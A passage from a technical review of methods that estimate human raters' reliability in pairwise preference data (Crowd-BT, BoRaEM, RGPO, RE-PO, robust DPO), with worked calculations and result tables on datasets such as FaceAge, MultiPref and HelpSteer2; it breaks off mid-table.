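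The test used clips from four Atari video games and 2,500 simulated raters, whose accuracy averaged 70%. Raters could also call two clips equally good. Each rater gave at most 20 labels, and at most ten raters judged any pair. An accuracy measured on 20 labels has a standard error of about 0.10, not much less than the standard deviation of these raters' true accuracies, which was 0.14. The rater's identity was therefore weak evidence by itself, and the other labels could help the network.

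Zhang and Kashima trained the same game-playing program on the rewards each method learned. The program scored higher on Seaquest and Enduro with Deep Crowd-BT than with plain Bradley–Terry or a majority vote, and it learned faster on all four games.

### Real people judging age and reading difficulty

Shejole and colleagues also tested the methods on two sets of human judgements. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons between 9,150 photographs of faces, each time saying which person was older. In the reading-difficulty set, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons between 472 passages, each time saying which was harder to read. The methods used only the comparisons, and the researchers checked the resulting rankings against the people's real ages and the passages' standardised reading levels.

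The reading-difficulty set comes from the paper in which Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT. Shejole and colleagues ran Crowd-BT and the model of Jin and colleagues again alongside BoRaEM. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Factor-BT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
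| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Signed model, fitted as in Jin and colleagues | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Signed model, fitted with BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, estimating reliability improved the ranking by at most 0.20 percentage points, or one pair in 500. The four methods that estimate reliability scored within 0.05 points of one another, although they model unreliable raters in different ways. FaceAge therefore gives little reason to prefer one of these methods to another.

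On reading difficulty, Crowd-BT was 1.98 points more accurate than plain Bradley–Terry and 0.43 points more accurate than BoRaEM. The paper gives no margins of error for these accuracies, and with only 472 passages, the difference between Crowd-BT and BoRaEM could easily be chance.

Shejole and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on reading difficulty to the dataset's small size and the subjectivity of the task. Size is probably not the main reason, because the average passage appeared in about 50 comparisons, almost as many as the average face photograph, which appeared in about 55.

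### Adding spammers to a real crowd

To test the methods on less reliable crowds, Shejole and colleagues added artificial raters to both datasets. They added between one and eight for every ten real raters, so artificial raters made up as much as 44.4% of the total. Each gave about as many labels as a real rater. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers to imitate raters who mislead on purpose. A further test mixed the three types in equal numbers.

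On FaceAge, BoRaEM and the two versions of the signed model from Jin and colleagues held up best as the number of artificial raters grew, followed by Crowd-BT and Factor-BT. Plain Bradley–Terry, which was only 0.20 points behind BoRaEM on the original data, got much worse.

On reading difficulty, BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the signed models again held up much better than plain Bradley–Terry. Factor-BT's results are less clear because the paper lists it among both the robust methods and those that were badly affected. Factor-BT's formula has no term for a rater who deliberately reverses the true preference.

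Artificial raters never made up more than 44.4% of the group, so these tests don't show what happens when most raters are dishonest.

### Why the gains are larger in simulations

How much an analyst can gain from scoring raters depends on how much the raters differ. Suppose every rater gives the same number of labels, the comparisons are close, and the analyst knows each rater's skill, b. If the analyst gives everyone equal weight instead of using the ideal weights, the number of labels needed for the same precision rises by a factor of

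average of b² / (average of b)²

With three reliable raters of skill b and one reversed rater of skill −b, the average of b² is just b², while the average skill is b/2. The factor is therefore 4. On close comparisons, a rater's skill is proportional to β in the signed model, so we can use β in the formula instead. For crowds like those in the tests, the factors are:

| Crowd | Factor |
|---|---|
| All raters equally skilled | 1 |
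| Error rates spread evenly from 15% to 40% | 1.1 |
| β spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1.3 |
| 44.4% guess, the rest equally skilled | 1.8 |
| Three reliable raters, one reversed | 4 |
| 44.4% reversed, all equally strong | 81 |
| β spread evenly from −1 to 1 | No limit |

Most of the large factors come from reversed raters. If nobody is reversed, an analyst can make up for the labels that equal weighting wastes by collecting more, but no number of labels is enough when reliable and reversed raters balance exactly, because their average skill is zero. This is why plain Bradley–Terry did so badly when Shejole and colleagues drew β from −1 to 1, and could beat the more complex methods when they drew β from 0 to 1.

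The factors are upper limits on the benefit, because a real method has to estimate the skills from the same labels. When the factor is only 1.1 or 1.3, small errors in those estimates could cancel the benefit.

FaceAge probably has a factor close to 1. Shejole and colleagues say the dataset already excluded raters who did badly on gold comparisons, which pair people of very different ages. Anyone who guessed or reversed their answers would have struggled to pass. Shejole and colleagues list no such cleaning for the reading-difficulty set, which may be why estimating reliability helped more there.

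The experiment with artificial raters supports this explanation. The photographs, the real labels and the methods stayed the same, and the advantage over plain Bradley–Terry grew when the researchers added unreliable raters. A more direct test would be to run the methods on the FaceAge labels from before the cleaning. That would show whether estimating reliability can replace gold comparisons, which we can't learn from the cleaned data.

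Changing the weights also can't improve results on FaceAge much. Some people look older or younger than they are, and most raters will misjudge them in the same direction. With about 55 comparisons per photograph, many of the remaining errors are probably of this kind.

Simulations also leave the methods' assumptions untested. In the tests of TriTrust and BoRaEM, the simulated raters followed the same formula that the program fitted. Each artificial spammer had one fixed habit. A real person may read carefully in the morning, guess in the afternoon and misunderstand one category of question throughout, but none of these tests included such a rater.

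### Checking the raters' scores

A company that wants to use the scores to decide whom to pay or keep needs to know whether the scores themselves are right. Only two of the four studies compared them with the truth, and both used simulated raters:

| Study | Raters | What the researchers compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated | Rewards, trust coefficients, robots' performance |
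| Chhan and colleagues | Simulated | Combined labels, raters' weights, robots' performance |
| Zhang and Kashima | Simulated | Scores in the games |
| Shejole and colleagues | Simulated and real | Ranking of the items |

A good ranking is weak evidence that the raters' reliability scores are right. Plain Bradley–Terry in effect gives every rater the same score, and on FaceAge its ranking was almost as accurate as BoRaEM's. BoRaEM's scores could therefore be wrong for many raters without much effect on its ranking.

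Researchers could use FaceAge to check the scores of real people, because the true ages show which labels were correct. The average rater gave 61 labels, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 61 labels has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. This is too imprecise to rank the 4,091 raters individually, but precise enough to test whether raters with high trust coefficients are more accurate as a group. The check would have to account for difficulty, because a good rater who got many pairs of similar age could make more mistakes than an average rater who got easier pairs.

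## What real preference data show about raters

FaceAge includes the real age of each person photographed, so researchers can check raters' comparisons against it. Datasets of language model replies have no known correct answers. Researchers can still measure how often raters agree with one another and with themselves, and they can run an estimation method on the labels, but they can't check the resulting scores against the truth.

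### How often raters agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts on each pair. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

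When raters choose each of two options equally often, kappa equals the average product in the three-rater formula. If all the experts were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, a kappa of 0.43 would mean a skill of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.83. Their real accuracy is probably lower, because close pairs make raters' errors related, which inflates the estimate.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but a model can match the labels more often than two experts agree with each other. If 80% of experts prefer report A, two of them agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks A matches 80% of their labels.

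Other projects report higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, while language models judging replies agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a set of 40,476 comparisons, reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements on a rating scale much more than small ones, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.43 above.

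Filtering can also raise agreement, as an older dataset in the same series shows. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three raters scored each of two replies to a prompt from 1 to 5, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.47 at first. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three most similar ratings and removed raters who often disagreed with others, then to 0.79 after the team dropped replies that still divided raters. By then, the team and its contractor had discarded about half of all the ratings.

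Keeping only the three most similar ratings raises agreement even if the raters are guessing. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three must get the same answer, so this rule would produce perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 was weaker because the scale had five points and most replies had only three ratings. A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), asked raters for direct preferences and used a similar filter. Its weighted kappa was 0.84 after filtering and 0.88 once the team had also removed ties.

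The ratings as collected show more conflict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favoured different replies and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

### Which datasets identify their raters

Agreement-based methods need repeated labels and rater codes. MultiPref has both, with four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons and codes for 227 raters. HelpSteer2 has repeated labels but no rater codes. Huang and colleagues tested their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), on only these two datasets because very few public ones have repeated labels.

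Other researchers have also lacked comparisons labeled by several raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset because those comparisons had only one rater each. Li and colleagues used a language model instead of human raters to generate the ten labels they needed per comparison.

Repeated labels are useful even without codes that identify the raters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 comparisons, enough to estimate the share of people who prefer one reply to within about 10 percentage points (one standard error). But when raters disagree on a comparison, its labels don't show whether some raters were careless or people have different tastes. To find out, the analyst has to follow the same raters across many comparisons, which requires codes.

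Even in MultiPref, any two raters have few comparisons in common. Each comparison has four raters, who form six pairs, so the dataset contains 62,766 pairings. If these were spread evenly over the 25,651 possible pairs of raters, each pair would share about 2.4 comparisons, too few for the three-rater formula to be useful.

Codes alone would not have solved this problem for HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues say that its roughly 1,000 raters rarely rated the same replies. If the work had been assigned at random, only about one pair of raters in ten would have shared any comparison.

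### What RGPO's scores mean

Huang and colleagues fitted a Dawid–Skene model with three possible answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they are tied. For each answer, the model estimates the chance that a rater labels the pair correctly when that answer is true. The rater's reliability score is the unweighted average of the three chances.

A rater who guesses without reading the replies scores 1/3, however they divide their guesses. If they pick the first reply 50% of the time, a tie 20% and the second reply 30%, they are right 50% of the time when the first reply is better, 20% when the replies are tied and 30% when the second is better, which averages 33%. A score of 0.5 is therefore better than guessing, unlike an accuracy of 0.5 when there are only two options.

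The 227 MultiPref raters had a mean score of 0.646, slightly less than halfway from guessing to perfect. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. But very different raters can have the same score:

| Rater | Right when the first is better | Right when tied | Right when the second is better | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Reverses every preference but recognises ties | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
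| Always finds the better reply but never reports a tie | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Makes all kinds of mistakes | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Huang and colleagues remove comparisons that the model considers tied before training, because preference training needs a winner and a loser. The third rater in the table would be ideal for such training, but scores the same as the fourth. The second scores the same as a guesser, but their labels would be very useful if flipped. The full set of estimated probabilities distinguishes all four raters, so a company should look at it before deciding whom to keep.

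As with other scores inferred from agreement, a low one could come from carelessness or from a minority taste.

Raters marked 69% of MultiPref labels "absolutely confident" and 27% "fairly confident", and said they were unsure or guessing on only 4%. Yet their scores imply that the average rater is wrong about a third of the time, averaged over the three cases. Either raters are overconfident, or many of these "errors" are firm preferences that differ from the group's.

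A few MultiPref raters scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to raters having very few labels, which is plausible. A rater with a true score of 0.65 who has judged nine comparisons, three of each kind, would score below 0.4 about 5% of the time by chance, even if the analyst knew every right answer. With 90 labels, this would almost never happen. The average MultiPref rater gave 184 labels, but a company that dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mostly be dismissing raters who gave too few labels to be scored reliably.

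### Six positions standing in for a thousand people

HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels listed first as one rater's work, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The six positions scored between 0.479 and 0.699, with a mean of 0.617. They interpret this as a sign that quality varies even in "small and curated groups".

But the six positions don't correspond to six individual raters. If each position contained a random mix of the same thousand or so raters, judging similar comparisons, the six scores would be almost identical. The differences must come from something else about the positions.

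The likely explanation is how the labels were collected. HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed strongly. If the published list keeps the order of collection, the later positions contain labels only for replies that caused strong disagreement, and would score lower even if the raters were equally reliable. Huang and colleagues found that the first three positions behaved alike and the fourth and fifth differed from them, which fits this explanation. The sixth position remains unexplained, because the procedure Wang, Dong and colleagues describe produces at most five ratings.

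Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions don't recover real identities and may add noise. They argue that the positions still capture useful differences, partly because RGPO also improved training on HelpSteer2. That may be true, since knowing which labels came from contentious comparisons could help a model. But a company can't learn anything about individual raters from the scores.

### Do the scores allow for difficulty?

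Huang and colleagues say that RGPO's scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, so a rater who judged many ambiguous ones "will not be unfairly penalized". They say this is because the model estimates the raters' reliability and the true preferences together.

The formulas don't support this. As in any basic Dawid–Skene model, nothing in them represents how hard a comparison is.

Suppose two raters are equally capable. Each is right on 95% of obvious comparisons and 60% of close ones, and none of the comparisons are ties. One rater receives mostly obvious comparisons and the other mostly close ones:

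| | Share of obvious comparisons | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88 |
| Rater 2 | 20% | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67 |

Even if the algorithm inferred every true preference correctly, it would rate the first rater as much more reliable.

Uncertainty about the true preference reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. If the model gives each reply an equal chance of being better, it counts either choice as half right. A rater then gets half a point whether or not they agree with the others, while a careful rater would get almost a full point on an obvious comparison.

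The claim is correct in one limited respect. The score gives equal weight to the three cases, so a rater who happens to receive many true ties isn't penalised for finding ties harder than clear preferences. But the score doesn't correct for differences in difficulty among comparisons with the same answer.

This matters a lot if a company sends its hardest comparisons to its experts, because the experts could end up with the lowest scores. Assigning comparisons at random largely avoids the problem, since every rater gets a similar mix of easy and hard ones.

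### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a comparison avoids some of these problems, because it compares a rater only with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues model the result as

chance of matching answers = 1/2 + attention × (1 − δ) / 2

Attention is the share of comparisons that the rater judges carefully. The number δ is the share of those carefully judged comparisons on which the second answer is no better than a coin toss, which allows for lapses of memory or changes of mind. A rater with an attention of 0.8 and a δ of 0.1 would give the same answer twice on 86% of comparisons.

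Checking the rater against an expert follows a similar formula, with 1 − δ replaced by a number c that measures how strongly the expert's preferences line up with the population's. If 70% of people prefer one reply in every pair, and the expert also has a 70% chance of choosing it, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. Checking 100 comparisons against the expert's would then estimate the rater's attention with a standard error of 0.62, which is too large to be useful, while 100 repeated questions would give a standard error of 0.08.

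The comparison depends on δ being small and known. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a fully attentive person should be consistent over time, but they base their calculations on a model, not on data from people who answered twice. From matching answers, the analyst can estimate only attention × (1 − δ), and so can't tell a careless rater from an attentive one who often changes their mind.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with real comparisons. Participants chose between two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which used personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers:

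| First answer | Same reply preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

This is a lot of inconsistency for people judging replies to their own questions. But the test was small, so the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch, so guessing would produce less than 50% agreement. The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too unstable to use and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

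People can be more consistent when they score similarity instead of picking a winner. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two replies were on a five-point scale and later rescored some pairs in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a looser standard than choosing the same winner, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

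Reversing the order is a useful precaution, because it exposes a habit that a plain repetition would reward:

| What the rater does | Same winner, same order | Same winner, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first reply | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer reply | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the worse reply | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the better reply | 100% | 100% |

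High consistency when pairs are shown in both orders rules out guessing and position habits, but not a preference for longer or worse replies. The delay between showings also has to be long enough for raters to forget their first answer, or the test measures memory.

### The case that some labels express no preference

An inconsistent rater may have been careless, but there is another possibility: the rater had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before they decide how to combine labels. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

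- **Non-attitudes:** The person has no view but answers because the task demands it.
- **Constructed preferences:** The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form a different one tomorrow.
- **Measurement artefacts:** The answer reflects a misreading or a fault in the task.
- **Genuine preferences:** The person has a view that stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

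Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research on surveys and decisions, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political questions at different times. Experiments have also found that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate".

Researchers searched two AI training datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material twice. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms.

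In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and reply. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

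PluriHarms compared harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. This evidence covers many raters but only three pairs of prompts, so it depends heavily on whether the prompts in each pair are equivalent.

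Raters who were more consistent than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise that cancels out. But part of the effect may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points.

All of this evidence comes from scores for single items, which can drift even when a person's ranking doesn't. Someone who gives two replies 60 and 50 on Monday and 80 and 70 on Friday has changed both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first. PluriHarms hints that rankings are steadier. When one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful than the other, raters put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points in only 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply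 is clearly better.

### How a single hidden preference could survive

Defenders of a single hidden preference can reply that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for inconsistent answers. If each label is an independent draw, a perfectly reliable rater judging a pair with a gap of 1.4 picks the better reply 80% of the time, and so gives the same answer twice on 68% of such pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). This matches the figure from the three-day test. The model also predicts more consistency when the preference is stronger, and the test found a difference in that direction.

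The same 68% can arise in another way. If 80% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, two people agree 68% of the time, but each person always agrees with themselves. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare how often people agree with themselves and with others on the same comparisons. If the two rates are equal, a shared preference with random variation is a good description, but if people agree with themselves much more often, they have stable differences in taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used datasets, so this test is seldom possible.

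If non-attitudes amount to coin tosses, they shrink the estimated gap between two replies, as other random errors do, but with enough labels they don't change which reply wins.

The defence fails when something in the task pushes raters in the same direction. Suppose 80% of people would choose A, but the wording of the instructions leads 40% of those people to choose B. A's share falls to 48%, so B wins, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong result look more certain. The raters would also make the same choices if they saw the same wording again, so the company would have to vary the wording to discover the problem.

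A model could include the effect of wording, as Factor-BT does with position. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are possible, but object that adding parameters doesn't help a developer decide what to do. A non-attitude should be dropped or given less weight, while a misleading instruction needs rewriting. They also say that nobody has yet shown whether using their consistency tests to filter or weight labels produces better reward models.

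## Language models trained with estimated reliability

RE-PO, RGPO and RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues' method, which scores each label separately) all use reliability estimates to train language models. In most published tests, an automatic judge preferred the replies of models trained this way. It is much less clear that the gains came from knowing which raters to trust.

### Choosing, weighting and reversing labels

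An estimate of rater reliability can affect training in three ways. When several raters have judged the same comparison, it can determine which output counts as the winner, or whether to drop the comparison as a tie. It can change how strongly a comparison influences the model. It can also reverse that influence, so that the model learns the opposite of the reported label.

RGPO chooses labels and weights them. It picks each winner with a Dawid–Skene model and drops the comparisons that the model considers ties. The weight of each remaining comparison depends on how far the raters agree, with more say for those who have higher reliability scores. Suppose three raters with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 vote for A, one with a score of 0.5 votes for B, and one with a score of 0.6 calls a tie. The calculation then goes as follows:

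1. Leave out the tie, because it favours neither side. The other four scores add up to 2.5.
2. Divide each side's scores by that total. A gets 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8 and B gets 0.2.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split: −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.72.
4. Subtract the entropy from 1, which gives a consistency of 0.28.
5. Convert this to a weight: (tanh(0.28) + 1) / 2 = 0.64.

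Training multiplies the DPO loss for this comparison by 0.64. A unanimous vote would get a weight of 0.88 and an even split 0.50, so an evenly split comparison still has 57% of the weight of a unanimous one.

The raters' scores have only a small effect on the weight. If all the raters in the example had the same score, the weight would be 0.59 instead of 0.64. The scores make no difference when the vote is unanimous. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) count 4,413 of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons as unanimous.

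### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The baseline runs weighted the raters' votes equally and also left out ties. Two benchmarks measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's replies to those of a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday prompts and reports a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer replies. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts.

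The table shows the results of training on MultiPref, without and with RGPO:

| Model and training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| Llama, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen, SimPO | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
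| Qwen, IPO | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |

RGPO slightly lowered Qwen's Arena-Hard results with DPO and IPO. On HelpSteer2, it also lowered Qwen's unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about half a point with each method.

The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still well below its level before SimPO.

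Huang and colleagues mark both DPO gains for Llama in the table as statistically significant, but they list only one random seed in their settings. Changing the seed can change the result as much as RGPO did. When Cho and colleagues trained DPO on another dataset with three seeds, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Still, chance is unlikely to explain RGPO's results as a whole, because the length-adjusted win rate rose in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method.

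The ablations, which remove one part of RGPO at a time, suggest that choosing the labels mattered more than weighting them. These are the results for DPO with Llama on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The benefit of weighting also depended on the formula. When Huang and colleagues used the consistency itself as the weight, which gives evenly split comparisons no influence, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.5%, the same as for plain DPO. They also tried six values of the constant that controls how much the weights vary. The win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% with no clear pattern, and was highest at the value that made the weights closest to equal.

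### Fewer comparisons, or better ones?

RGPO also changes which comparisons the language model is trained on. It classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for the equal vote, which left 7,424 for training instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. The Dawid–Skene model cannot represent a close comparison, so it probably labels many comparisons with scattered votes as ties.

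Huang and colleagues see the extra ties as a benefit because they remove ambiguous comparisons that would interfere with training. This may well help, but a developer could also remove comparisons that divide raters by counting votes, without scoring the raters. RGPO also reportedly took 19% less time for one pass through MultiPref, because it had 19% fewer comparisons to process.

To show that the gain doesn't come only from discarding doubtful data, Huang and colleagues ran DPO after removing labels that raters had marked as unsure or guesses. This raised the length-adjusted win rate to 36.1% and the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, both below full RGPO. But the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), much less data than RGPO removed. Even so, its Arena-Hard score was almost the same as the 45.4% for RGPO's labels without the weights. A fairer test would discard the most divided comparisons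 until 7,424 remained, then train ordinary DPO on those.

### RE-PO without rater codes

*RE-PO* reports gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. The main experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback and datasets that don't identify the raters, so the method estimated a single reliability for all the labels. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for two models and four training methods, including CPO, another variant of DPO. Label smoothing, a simple alternative, treats every label as slightly uncertain.

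| Training method | Mistral-7B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat standard training in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average. Label smoothing beat RE-PO in two.

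The 7.0-point gain for DPO with Mistral depended on two settings. The main experiments started reliability at 0.9 and moved it a tenth of the way towards each new batch's average. With seven other combinations, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points over DPO. Starting at 0.99 or 0.75 instead of 0.9 removed more than half of the gain. Part of the 7.0 points may be luck, because the settings were compared on the same benchmark used to measure the gain.

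Cho and colleagues tested RE-PO alongside their own method and found no average improvement over DPO. They compared each trained model directly with one trained by DPO on the same data, so a score of 50% means no improvement. Across 57 combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark, RE-PO averaged 49.2%. On UltraFeedback, it averaged 51.2% with Llama-3-8B, 48.9% with Mistral-7B and 44.0% with Qwen2.5-7B.

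This wasn't an exact replication, because the starting models and the judge were different. A rival team also chose the same training settings for every dataset, which could hurt a method that is sensitive to its settings. RE-PO did better in some of the team's tests with added label errors. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 55.1% against DPO on one dataset, but only 49.8% on another. None of these runs used rater codes, so they test how RE-PO handles doubtful labels, not how well it can tell raters apart.

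### RE-PO with rater codes

Rater codes matter most when the model gives a label a low probability. For example, if that probability is 0.3 and the rater's reliability is 0.95, RE-PO estimates a 0.89 chance that the label is right. With a rater whose reliability is 0.65, the estimate is 0.44. Without codes, both raters would share a reliability of 0.8, and the estimate would be 0.63 for both labels.

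On MultiPref, where each of the 227 raters had a separate reliability estimate, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. Using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge gave similar gains of 2.7 and 4.1 points. With the original judge, the gain for Llama was larger than on the data without rater codes (4.4 points against 3.3), but the gain for Mistral was smaller (3.0 against 7.0). The datasets also differ in other ways, so these results don't show whether the codes helped. The comparison lacks a control run on MultiPref that treats all 227 raters as one.

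Most raters ended with a reliability close to 1, with a tail of lower scores. The main group moved closer to 1 when the starting value was higher, although the starting value shouldn't matter with enough informative data. DPO normally begins with the trained model identical to the frozen copy, so every gap is zero and every label has a probability of 0.5. At that point, RE-PO's formula returns the starting reliability unchanged, and the estimate moves only as the model learns to tell the outputs apart. A short training run can therefore leave the final scores dependent on the starting value.

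Huang and colleagues scored the same 227 raters on a different scale, so the averages can't be compared directly, though the rankings could be. If the two methods disagreed about which raters were best, at least one set of scores would be unsuitable for deciding which raters to keep.

RE-PO's controlled test provides better evidence about the reliability scores. The researchers treated GPT-4o's labels on pairs from UltraFeedback as the truth, gave each simulated rater a copy of the dataset, and flipped a chosen share of the labels in it. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and compared the estimated reliabilities with the true ones. With one rater, the estimate closely followed the true reliability as errors increased. With two, the estimates correctly stayed steady for the rater whose reliability was unchanged and fell for the one who became less reliable.

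The test shows that RE-PO can measure random errors when each rater labels a whole dataset. But the average MultiPref rater gave only 184 labels, and real raters' mistakes aren't random flips. The test also didn't include raters who shared a bias or reversed only one category of labels.

### Correcting for one global error rate

Other methods don't try to find out which raters or labels are wrong. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, assumes that a known share of all labels, ε, is flipped at random. It replaces the usual loss with

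[(1 − ε) × loss for the reported label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

This formula, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss that DPO would have on the correct labels. For example, if ε is 0.2, the formula is 1.33 times the loss for the reported label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one.

The effect on a single label is quite different from RE-PO's. The table shows the push towards the reported label when 20% of labels are wrong, with RE-PO's reliability set to 0.8:

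| Model's probability for the label | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |

Random label flips shrink the learned gaps, and robust DPO compensates by pushing the model harder towards every label. This correction is right on average, but it pushes hardest towards the label that most contradicts the model's predictions. RE-PO gives that label almost no weight, which helps if the label is wrong and does harm if it is correct.

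Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, flipping 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with three random seeds per setting, and a reward model judged its replies to 2,000 prompts. The table gives the win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, after two passes through the data:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
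|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
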